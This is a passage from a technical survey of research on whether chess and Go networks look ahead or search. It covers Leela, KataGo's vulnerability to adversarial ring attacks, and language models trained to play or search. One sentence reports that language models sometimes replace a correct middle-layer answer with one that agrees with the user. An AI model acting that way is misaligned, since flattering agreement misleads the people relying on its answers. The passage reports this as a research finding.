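An attention head has one weight for every pair of squares, or $64\times 64=4096$ weights. In head L12H12, the weight that carries information from the third ply's destination square to the first ply's was the largest in 29.8% of the puzzles. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

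Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later ply to an earlier one. That description fits the patching results, in which the important square changes around layer 12 from the third ply's destination to the first ply's. But the single weight has a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, so it can't be the only route.

A network that looks ahead also has to compute what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the way knights move, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, a rook head could use the information at h4 to determine that a rook there would attack along the h-file.

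To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third ply's destination square, but only in the attention heads that match the piece making that move. They left open the connection to the piece's starting square, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used puzzles with solutions longer than three plies, where the third ply still has consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces or a random square had little effect.

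### Reading a future move from the activations

Patching and ablation show that the third ply's destination holds something important, but not what it holds. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to name the square. The probe starts from the destination $t_1$ of the first move, which Leela's output provides, and scores every square $y$ as a possible destination $t_3$ of the third ply:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

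Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the network's activations at the two squares, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are the probe's learned parameters. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula copies the way an attention head matches a query with a key, because the findings about L12H12 gave reason to think the information might be available in this form.

After layer 12, the probe identified the destination square of the move two plies ahead in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. A probe on an untrained copy of Leela was correct in 15%. A second probe of the same form identifies the square the piece moves from. The 92% applies only to the filtered puzzles, where the line is nearly forced and Leela is known to play it correctly. In an ordinary position, the move two plies ahead depends on the opponent's choice, and no probe could predict it so well.

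These experiments are evidence of look-ahead but not of search, because they follow only one line of play. In an online post about his team's study, Erik Jenner writes that he strongly suspects Leela sometimes compares lines, but he had only anecdotal evidence.

### Look-ahead or long patterns

A reader of the post replied that even the term "look-ahead" was too strong, and later expanded the argument in a longer critique. On this view, Leela has learned multi-move patterns. It has seen many positions where the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file, and it has learned that moving the knight to g6 tends to win.

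At first, such a network would also play the move when it fails. For example, if Black has a bishop on d2, it can retreat to h6 to block the check when the rook reaches h4, and White has lost a knight for nothing. The move also fails if Black has a knight on g2, which can capture the rook on h4. With enough training examples, the network would learn these exceptions one by one.

A network like this would produce the same experimental results. It has to check whether h4 is available to the rook, so damaging the activations at h4 would worsen its play. It has to combine that fact with others before scoring the move to g6, so some attention head must carry the information there. Once the network has recognised the pattern, a probe can decode the rook move associated with it. The critic argues that both accounts require the network to contain the same information and differ only in how the network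 produces it.

The difference should appear in positions unlike any in the training data. If no training game contained a bishop blocking this kind of mate, a pattern recogniser would have learned nothing that rules out the knight sacrifice. A network that looks ahead would apply the rook move, find that the bishop can reach h6, and reject the sacrifice.

Jenner replied that the two accounts are ends of a spectrum. A network might learn the exception only for a rook on h4, for any rook on the h-file, or for rook mates anywhere on the board. It might also learn a general rule that covers bishop mates and trapped queens. The broader the rule, the more it resembles an algorithm. He places Leela in the middle, and argues that the attention heads in particular are evidence of mechanisms used across many positions.

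The critic still objected that, even if there is no sharp boundary between look-ahead and pattern recognition, some mechanisms are clearly pattern recognition and would give the results that Jenner and colleagues report. This is a fair objection to the patching and the probe. It is weaker against the ablation of piece-movement heads, because the network uses the same rook heads in many different puzzles. But a pattern recogniser could also use general components to determine which squares a rook attacks, so the ablation doesn't rule out pattern recognition either.

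The critic also ran his own test using Leela's value output, because a network that chooses a move after finding a forced mate should also predict a win. He gathered composed chess problems, which are often harder and stranger than positions from games, and kept 1,895 in which only one move wins. Leela chose the winning move in slightly over half of them.

In the mate problems that Leela solved, its average predicted chance of winning was only about 40%, however long the mate was. In those it failed, the figure was about 30%. It also tended to solve longer mates more often than shorter ones, although a search would find longer mates harder. (Composers may put the most surprising first moves in short problems, which would help to explain this.)

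Jenner suspected that many of these problems were too hard, and that Leela often found the first move because it looked natural. His own dataset leaves out such cases, since the tiny network would tend to find natural-looking moves too. The critic accepted that the results also fit a network that relies mostly on patterns and occasionally looks ahead. The test is therefore better evidence of how much of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead than of whether Leela looks ahead at all. Jenner and the critic largely agree on how much, and Jenner thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part.

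### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

The critic proposed training a network to give two answers for each position: the best move and whether there is a forced mate. The researcher would remove one type of mate from the forced-mate examples but leave it in the best-move examples. The network would then learn to play the mating moves without being taught that they lead to mate. If it looks ahead, it could follow its own moves to the end and detect the mate, but if it relies on patterns, it should miss it.

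Jenner pointed out a weakness in this design. If both outputs use the same layers, a narrow type of mate might carry over from one answer to the other without look-ahead, because those layers already represent the pattern.

Withholding a combination from the whole training set would be more informative. In the example, the training data could include knight sacrifices on g6 and bishops blocking checks elsewhere, but never a bishop refuting this sacrifice. The experimenter would then test whether the network rejects the knight move when a bishop on d2 can reach h6. Repeating the experiment with wider gaps, such as removing every blocked rook mate and then every blocked mate, would show how far along Jenner's spectrum the network is.

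If the network passes the test, patching could connect its behavior to a mechanism. Altering the network's representation of the bishop's future move to h6 should make it play the sacrifice again. The experiment would require training several networks from scratch on carefully filtered data, whereas studies of Leela so far have used an existing network whose training games the researchers did not control.

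### Longer lines and a second branch

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested how far ahead the effects reach in the same Leela network. Patching the destination square of the fifth ply affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. Cruz also found an effect for the seventh ply, and describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead. That count includes the move about to be played, so the seventh ply comes six plies after it.

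The evidence for the seventh ply is thin. Patching its destination had only a small effect, and a probe predicted it only slightly better than a probe on a randomly initialised network did. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is close to the limit of what the network can do.

L12H12's behavior in longer lines is more important for the dispute. In three-ply puzzles, the head matters most when the opponent captures on the square the solver has just moved to and the solver then moves to a different square. Cruz found that the head also responds to this sequence at plies three to five and, to some extent, at plies five to seven. This supports Jenner's reply, because a mechanism that works at several points in a line is more general than a memory of one combination.

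But the head matters more in lines that end in mate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't. Some types of puzzle depend on neither. This looks more like a set of mechanisms for different tactical situations than a single procedure that runs on every line. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

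Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. To find positions with two plausible first moves, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each move a probability of at least 30% and gave the next two plies in both lines at least 70%. Lines ending in mate did not qualify, and the first and third plies of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and some further conditions.

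When Cruz patched the destination square of the first move in either of the two lines, Leela became more likely to play the other line. Patching the destination square of a line's third ply often had the same effect. So the network represents future moves from both lines, and its representation of a later move in one line can change which line it chooses.

Whether this counts as comparing branches depends on where the comparison takes place. Leela's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability. If both first moves have a score of 2, each has a probability of 50%. If patching then lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73%, although its own score hasn't changed. Two separate mechanisms, each supporting its own first move, would produce the reported result.

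Cruz's other findings fit this simpler account. In the puzzles with two lines, L12H12 carried information from the third ply to the first within each line, with little exchange between the lines. Patching the opponent's moves also had no significant direct effect, although a probe could read them from the activations. Measuring A's score before the network turns scores into probabilities would help test this account, because damaging line B could change that score only if the two lines interact inside the network.

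This result is the best evidence that Leela looks ahead along more than one line at once. Of the four criteria for search, it shows that the network represents future moves from at least two alternatives and that these representations causally affect its choice. It doesn't show that the network estimates the value of the position at the end of each line or takes the opponent's best reply into account. Choosing the higher-scoring of two moves is not enough to show search, because a policy that scores each move by its features does the same.

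Cruz also built some positions by hand in which White could force mate in two with either of two first moves. Leela did not always choose one of them. A three-ply search would find both mates every time, so any look-ahead in the network does not reliably determine its move.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues examined failures of this kind in a 2025 study, which they have since revised. They adapted the logit lens to Leela, so that they could read a complete set of move probabilities after each layer and let the layers play against one another as separate players. These are the tournament ratings when each player always chose its top move:

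| Moves read from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the final output | 2268 |

Measured with the logit lens, playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, hardly changes in the middle layers, and more than doubles over the last three. The late rise begins at layer 12, where attention head L12H12 carries information about the third ply to the first move's square. That timing fits look-ahead but isn't strong evidence for it, because the logit lens can miss information in the middle layers.

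The preferred move can change from layer to layer, rather than just becoming more certain. In one puzzle, greedy captures ranked highest in the early layers, a check at layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12, all of which lose. The winning knight sacrifice ranked highest only in the final output.

Sandmann and colleagues also found puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not, which they call forgotten puzzles. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters and also required Leela to find the later moves of the solution once the earlier ones had been played. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

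An intermediate layer might choose the right move by luck, because some earlier layers favor captures and checks anyway, and about 78% of the solutions begin with a capture and 77% with a check (many are both). To rule out luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

The results were similar to those for solved puzzles. The third ply's destination was unusually important in the middle and later layers. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

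They also examined forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the weight removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of these. The look-ahead mechanism is therefore largely intact in forgotten puzzles and contributes to the solution in many of them. In the other 70%, the network may have carried the information by other routes or found the move in another way.

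A late part of the network must then replace the winning move with another. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the final attention step, so the change happened in the last layer's MLP. The replacement was a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, in 68.3% of cases, which suggests that the last layers favour safe play.

To measure such preferences, Sandmann and colleagues used features from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of a player's king. For a feature $c$, they calculated how much the moves preferred by layer $\ell$ would change it on average:

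$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m)-c(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. If a layer gave 60% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference would be $0.6\times 10-0.4\times 20=-2$. Early and middle layers preferred moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

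They then altered the activations to push the network away from these preferences. The best setting, at layer 13, made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same setting but lost 129 that it had solved before. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

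This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that the steering uncovers a solution the network had already calculated. Most puzzle solutions are forcing moves, so a general push towards aggression would raise the puzzle score even if the network had calculated nothing. With the same setting, Leela also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that it had previously not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover.

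Leela learns to match the results of MCTS, not to solve puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the training target was at fault by running the training search on each forgotten puzzle. The search placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so the target would have been correct. Puzzles like these are probably rare in training, and the network seems to apply a usually reliable preference to positions where it fails.

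In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. An outside program that looked one ply ahead and compared those two values would usually have preferred the correct move, but Leela did not choose it in a single pass from the original position. This suggests that even when the network represents the winning line, it does not reliably use the values of later positions to choose a move the way a search would.

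### A chess language model and a network with a skill setting

Leela receives the board directly, whereas a language model works with text. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied a small transformer that is closer to a language model, although it was trained only on chess. It has the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and learned to predict the next token in records of human games. Each move takes two tokens, one for the starting square and one for the destination.

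Davis and Sukthankar averaged attention patterns over the first ten plies of 1,000 games. Many heads showed a regular pattern, with some attending only to earlier starting squares or earlier destinations and others only to one player's moves. Most of these heads were in the first seven layers. A model would need components like these to work out the board position from a list of moves.

The researchers then applied the logit lens. Early layers already gave high ranks to moves that the final layer also ranked highly, but the top move often emerged only in the last three layers. This pattern would be expected if the early layers narrow the options to plausible moves and later layers refine the choice. However, openings are highly predictable, and the study did not test for future moves. The researchers' suggestion that the last five layers handle long-term strategy is a guess.

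A third kind of chess network can play at different strengths without any change to its weights. Maia-3 learned to imitate human players of different levels, and takes an Elo rating as part of its input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised that rating from 700 to 2500 and measured which layers most influenced a move. The network had eight layers and 23 million parameters.

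For each move, Litman switched off every attention head in turn and recorded how much the move's score changed. The average depth of the computation is then

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $\ell$. For forks that attack the king and queen together, this average moved between 0.52 and 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose. The shift was largest for knight forks. Two heads in later layers became much more influential, and one of them attends to squares a knight's move away.

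Stronger human players look further ahead, but Litman's other measurements don't support the conclusion that the network does too when it imitates them. Quiet moves and blunders that leave a piece undefended also shifted to deeper layers. If deeper layers were following the line further, longer forced mates should have shifted more, but the length of the mate made no clear difference. Litman compared the shift for each puzzle's solution with the shift for the best other move in the same position. The excess was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. The extra depth seems to come from more specialised knowledge about particular moves, at least for knight forks.

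### What carries over to general-purpose models

The experiments on Leela show that a transformer can learn to use future moves within one forward pass, without a search program or being designed to do so. General-purpose language models are also transformers, so their basic design doesn't rule out the same ability. But Jenner and colleagues warn that their chess results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

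Leela has several advantages over a language model. It doesn't need to use layers to reconstruct the board, its input includes part of the geometry of chess, and its attention isn't limited to earlier tokens. It also trained on the results of searches, which reward it for identifying sacrifices that work, whereas a language model trained on human game records also learns from the many times people missed them.

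The findings about particular heads are even less likely to transfer to language models. In Leela, h4 has its own token in every layer, so Jenner and colleagues knew where to look for a rook's future move to h4. A list of moves may contain no token for h4 if no piece has moved there. A language model might store the future move at the last token, spread it over several tokens, or not represent it.

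The forgotten puzzles bear more directly on how to test language models, because Leela often represents a winning line and then plays something else. A missed tactic therefore doesn't show that a network failed to look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in language models, where middle layers contain a correct answer that later layers replace, for example with one that agrees with the user. They also warn that this forgetting may be more visible in a model that runs without a search program, because MCTS corrects many of Leela's mistakes.

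The method of choosing positions should transfer more easily. A researcher could take two open-weight language models of different strength, keep the chess positions that only the stronger one solves, and look for small changes to the board that affect only the stronger model's answer. Patching could then show which tokens carry the difference. The model would have to answer without writing any analysis first, because otherwise it could work out the later moves in its text and would not need to represent them in a single pass.

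## Go and the reading of long forced sequences

The chess experiments follow lines of three to seven plies, short enough for a network to have learned them as patterns. Go has forced sequences many times longer, and their outcome can depend on a single distant stone.

### The rules and the ladder

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one removes the whole group. A move that leaves an enemy group with one liberty is an *atari*, a threat to capture it on the next turn. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, or alive, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

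A ladder is a chase made up of ataris. Suppose White has a stone on D4, Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3, and it is Black's turn. (Letters name the columns, leaving out I, and numbers count the rows from the bottom.)

1. Black plays D5, which leaves the white stone with one liberty, E4.
2. White extends to E4 and now has two liberties, F4 and E5.
3. Black plays F4, which leaves only E5.
4. White extends to E5 and again has two liberties, E6 and F5.

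Black continues with E6, White with F5, Black with G5 and White with F6. The pattern moves one point up and one to the right every four plies. If the rest of the board is empty, the chase ends in the top right corner, where Black captures 30 stones on the 59th ply.

With an extra white stone on Q16, the first 45 plies are the same, but on the 46th White extends to Q15, connects to the extra stone and has three liberties. Black can no longer give atari and is left with two long lines of weak stones, so the chase was a mistake from the first move. If the extra stone is on N16 instead, three points to the left, it touches neither side's path and the ladder works.

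Ladders are a good test of search depth because White has only one way to keep running at each step, so the search hardly branches. A network that used one layer per ply would need 46 layers to reach the white stone at Q16. But the chase follows a fixed diagonal, so a player can instead look along it for a white stone, and Q16 is only 12 diagonal steps from D4. A correct answer therefore shows that a network has taken the distant stone into account, but not that it has played out the moves.

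### Help from ordinary code

Silver and colleagues reported in their AlphaGo Zero paper that the program learned ladders only late in training, although people learn them early. The original AlphaGo, by contrast, received the result of a ladder search as an input, according to a passage from its paper quoted in the forum discussion *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, also has inputs for liberties and ladders, according to a passage from its paper quoted in another forum thread, *A very simple game*.

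KataGo uses the ladder input to make training more efficient. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) lists it among changes that together made KataGo's training several orders of magnitude more efficient than that of earlier programs. When KataGo handles a ladder correctly, its network may therefore just be using the answer supplied in its input.

Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, has no such input. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela points out that a ladder can take about 60 moves to read. Leela Zero's Monte Carlo tree search can follow a line that far only if the policy network keeps giving a high probability to the next move in the ladder, so even an explicit search depends on learned patterns here.

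The ladder input doesn't prevent every mistake. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, a user describes a position in which a KataGo network recommended a losing ladder after more than 500,000 simulations. An earlier network handled it correctly. This is a single position, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

### Attacks with ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surround and capture it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

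The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where such an attack was under way. The original adversary then stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these others, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision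 transformer, whose attention can connect distant points directly.

| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | 1 million | 82% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
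| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The first five rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. The attackers differ, so the rows don't rank the defences exactly. The figures for 1 million and 10 million simulations rest on 50 games each, and the one for 100,000 on 40.)

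Each defence worked against the attacks it had been trained on, but not against new variants. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move. At 4,096 simulations, it won only 4%. How well search defends against an attack can depend on the variant.

### Why search does not repair the evaluation

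KataGo fails despite running a real MCTS because the search gets its leaf values from the network. If the network wrongly evaluates the ring as alive, it makes the same error at almost every leaf before the capture. Averaging the leaf values doesn't remove this error, because averaging only cancels errors that differ from leaf to leaf.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 simulations stop before the capture and return a value of +0.98, while ten reach it and return −1. The average is

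$$\frac{990\times 0.98-10\times 1}{1000}\approx 0.96$$

and the program still expects to win easily. A bigger search should eventually send more simulations to the capture, but it may find the danger only after the ring is beyond saving. Wang and colleagues had to increase the number of simulations about 2,400-fold to bring the attacker's win rate down from 97.3% to 72%.

So KataGo, like Leela in the chess tests, can search and still play much worse in some kinds of position than in others.

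David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the error arises because the network counts eyes by passing partial counts along a group from one point to the next. In a ring, the same partial count could go around more than once, so the network would count too many eyes and evaluate the group as alive. This method would work on groups without a loop, which are much more common. The hypothesis is untested. The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely meet an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

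### Looking inside Go networks

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studies Leela Zero's network with MCTS switched off. The network has 47 million parameters and receives only the recent board positions and whose turn it is, so any knowledge of ladders must come from its layers. Using a technique similar to the logit lens, Du found channels that keep an interpretable role from layer to layer. Each channel holds one number per point of the board.

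Du then looked for the parts of the network that detect ladder breakers, stones that save the fleeing group as Q16 does. Du found that a small set of components was causally responsible, and that one channel mattered far more than the others. That channel appears about as early in the network as information from the distant stone could arrive.

That timing is a clue to how the network reads the ladder. Leela Zero's convolutional layers each pass information at most one point across the board, so information about a stone on Q16 needs at least 12 layers to reach D4. If the channel already holds the ladder's outcome by then, the network must be using something like the diagonal shortcut, because playing out 46 plies at one per layer would take many more layers. But the channel might hold only the stone's location, with later layers working out the consequences. Du presents the finding as a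 first step towards understanding the mechanism.

Other studies show what Go networks represent, but not whether they look ahead. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) trained linear probes on two policy networks, one that had learned by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. The probes could predict from the networks' activations whether human commentators would mention terms such as *atari*.

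Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a position containing a ring of stones and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This links the channels to the weakness but doesn't show what they compute.

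### Language models playing Go

There is much less evidence on how language models play Go than on how they play chess. Go has no equivalent of the large collections of rated games and puzzle results available for chess, and most of the evidence comes from one family of specially trained models. No published study appears to have examined a language model's internal computations while it plays Go.

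*Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024) reports an early test on a 5×5 board. A language model played Black in 20 games against an MCTS program that ran 1,000 simulations per move, and finished an average of 8.0 points behind. When an external MCTS program used the language model in a search of 50 simulations, the combined system finished an average of 11.9 points ahead, while plain MCTS with 50 simulations finished 1.3 points ahead. The model's judgements therefore improved the search, even though the model played badly alone.

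*Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) reports that a language model trained on Go predicted the board after a move almost perfectly. This task tests the update rule $T$, which in Go includes removing captured stones. The researchers found that training the model to play required too many resources, so they didn't test whether it could use this ability to choose moves.

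The strongest results are for LoGos, which Ma, Li and colleagues built from general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (*Mixing Expert Knowledge*, 2026). They had KataGo analyse 10 million positions from 19×19 games and turned its output into text containing several candidate moves, a continuation and estimated chance of winning for each, and a final choice. They trained the models on this text together with reasoning about mathematics and code, then used reinforcement learning to reward moves that KataGo ranked highly.

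To test the models, Ma and colleagues counted how often their move was among KataGo's candidates in 1,000 positions:

| Player | Moves among KataGo's candidates |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Network imitating human beginners | 67.4% |
| Network imitating top amateurs and professionals | 87.8% |
| LoGos, 7 billion parameters | 88.1% |
| LoGos, 32 billion parameters | 88.6% |

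The three general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how current models would do. The test also doesn't separate illegal moves from legal but poor ones.

Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at about professional level. The scores support this only in part, because the test doesn't measure how damaging a bad move is. In one game against Golaxy, a strong Go program, LoGos led for about 160 moves and then lost its advantage within the next 40. At one point it wrote that it had to answer Black's last move, and it played nearby, but KataGo rated a move elsewhere higher. Answering locally is a common and often sound habit in Go, so this looks like a misapplied heuristic.

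Part of the difficulty was tracking the board. LoGos received only a list of moves, and its accuracy fell as games got longer. When Ma and colleagues trained a version that also received the board as a grid of numbers, accuracy stayed high after 200 moves.

LoGos writes out variations, often several moves long, with an estimated chance of winning for each. This has the form of a search, but the estimates don't always determine the choice. In one published answer, LoGos gave all three candidate moves a 52.3% chance of winning and chose between them by general principles. Training on written variations helped. When Ma and colleagues replaced them with the best move alone in the first stage of training, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed below 50% on the test even after reinforcement learning. That comparison doesn't show whether the variations in a particular answer affect its move.

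Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested whether a model could recognize atari, a basic skill that ladders require. They trained the smaller LoGos model further to name Go terms and estimate the value of moves, then gave it 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone. In each pair, the same move was an atari in one position but not in the other. The model classified both correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it called the move an atari both times.

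The change also made the move much worse. By KataGo's estimate, its average winning chance fell from 48.0% in the first position to 4.6% in the second, where an alternative offered 48.6%. The model put the two moves on opposite sides of 50% in just 87 of the second positions, and it preferred the better move in only 17 of those. When it wrongly labelled the move an atari and showed a clear preference, it favoured that move 90.8% of the time. A rule that ataris are usually good would produce this pattern, although Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the label causes the preference.

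The model also recognised atari less often when the threatened group was larger, with accuracy falling from 69.8% for two stones to 58.0% for five or more. In the ladder from D4, Black gives atari 29 times against a group that keeps growing. A player who judged each atari correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all 29 correctly only about 75% of the time. This model is far less accurate, so it could not reliably read a long ladder one move at a time.

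## Search written out in the reasoning text

A language model makes a pass through all its layers for each token it writes, and each pass can build on the text so far. A chain of dependent steps therefore does not have to fit into a single pass. A model with 64 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs 64,000 layers in sequence, about five times as many as Leela's network runs for 800 evaluations. Reasoning models often write many more tokens. GPT-5 averaged about 17,000 per board on the randomly assembled chess positions of Pleiss and colleagues.

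The model can also store the search tree in the text, but the tree has to be small. At 20 tokens per position, writing out every line of chess to three plies would take almost 900,000 tokens. A tree with three candidate moves and two options at each of the next two plies has only 21 positions, or about 420 tokens. A model that searches in writing therefore needs learned patterns to decide which moves to write down, much as AlphaZero needs its policy network.

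### Finding the way back through the text

An engine stores a link from each position to the one before it. A reasoning trace usually has only a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", and the model must infer which position to return to. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to write out searches for three one-player puzzles: restacking blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban. For comparison, they put the same model inside an ordinary search program that kept the tree and used the model to score one possible step at a time.

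The writing model could use everything it had already tried, while the scoring model was given only the current state, the possible step and the goal. Even so, the writing model did not reliably do better. Kang and colleagues then changed the training text to identify the earlier state that each step continued from. After this change, the writing model solved more puzzles in fewer steps and outperformed the search program.

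The comparison with the search program is uneven, because the program applied the puzzle's rules exactly while the writing model had to work out each new state itself. But both versions of the writing model had to do this, so the links seem to have helped. A written search can apparently fail because the model loses track of its position in the search tree, even when the text contains all the necessary information.

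### A model trained to search

Schultz and colleagues built both kinds of search described earlier, one with an outside MCTS program and one written out by the model. They covered four games: chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. (In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board made of hexagons.)

Each training example follows a fixed format. It opens with commands that name the game and the requested outputs. The model then receives either a position, or a position and a move from which it must write the next position. Next, it lists legal moves with a value for each, then names the best one. Stockfish supplied the chess values, which were converted into chances of winning and sorted into 64 ranges, each with its own token. The training data included 3.1 billion positions from chess, 1.2 billion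 from Chess960, 126 million from Hex and 22 million from Connect Four.

The trained model applied the update rule $T$ reliably. It wrote the next chess position correctly in 100.0% of the puzzles tested and on 99.6% of randomly generated boards.

When an outside program ran MCTS with this model, play improved in all four games:

| Player | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
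| MCTS with random playouts | 805 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model alone | 2923 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| Model with 100 simulations | 2988 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| Model with 500 simulations | 3131 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| Model with 1,000 simulations | 3157 | 1561 | 499 | – |
| Model with 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 1602 | – | – |
| Stockfish, level 20 | 3474 | 2053 | – | – |

(The chess column gives estimated ratings on an outside scale. The other columns start from zero for plain MCTS, so they can't be compared with each other. In Connect Four and Hex, the model alone used a cruder way of reading its own values than it did with search, which may account for part of the first jump.)

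In chess, each doubling of the number of simulations between 100 and 2,000 added about 50 rating points on average. A search of 100 simulations took 40 seconds and one of 2,000 took 12 minutes, while Stockfish had two seconds per move. The chess ratings come from a scale for fast games, which the system was too slow to play. In Hex, Schultz and colleagues used ordinary code to supply the rules because they had not trained the model enough to track the board.

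The program sent 16 positions to the model at once to save time. Smaller batches always gave better play, as one would expect if each simulation benefits from the results of earlier ones.

To train a model to write out its search, Schultz and colleagues converted trees of chess positions evaluated by Stockfish into text. The text follows one candidate move and its continuations, returns to the starting position for the next candidate, and ends with the move minimax would choose. The prompt sets how many moves to consider at each position and how many plies to search beyond the model's ordinary list of values. They started with the model already trained on the games and trained it further on a mix of these trees and the earlier kind of example.

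The trained model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. In one published example, the model initially favoured a move to d6 in its list of values. After following its three best moves one ply further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The paper reports results for written search only in chess, where playing strength rose with the size of the tree, up to four moves per position and two extra plies.

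This text meets the first three criteria for search, since it contains later positions, compares several branches and carries their values back to the first move. The rise in strength suggests that the writing also affects the choice of move. However, extra tokens can also help by adding forward passes without adding any reasoning. Schultz and colleagues cite research in which language models got better at some problems by writing meaningless filler. Only an experiment that edits the tree would separate these effects.

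Both systems are evidence of what a language-model architecture can learn from direct instruction. The model trained only on games can't hold a conversation. Its developers trained it on billions of evaluated positions, then taught it a search procedure step by step. A general-purpose model's training data includes writing about chess analysis, but that alone doesn't give it a reliable update rule or teach it to consistently pass values back from later positions to earlier ones.

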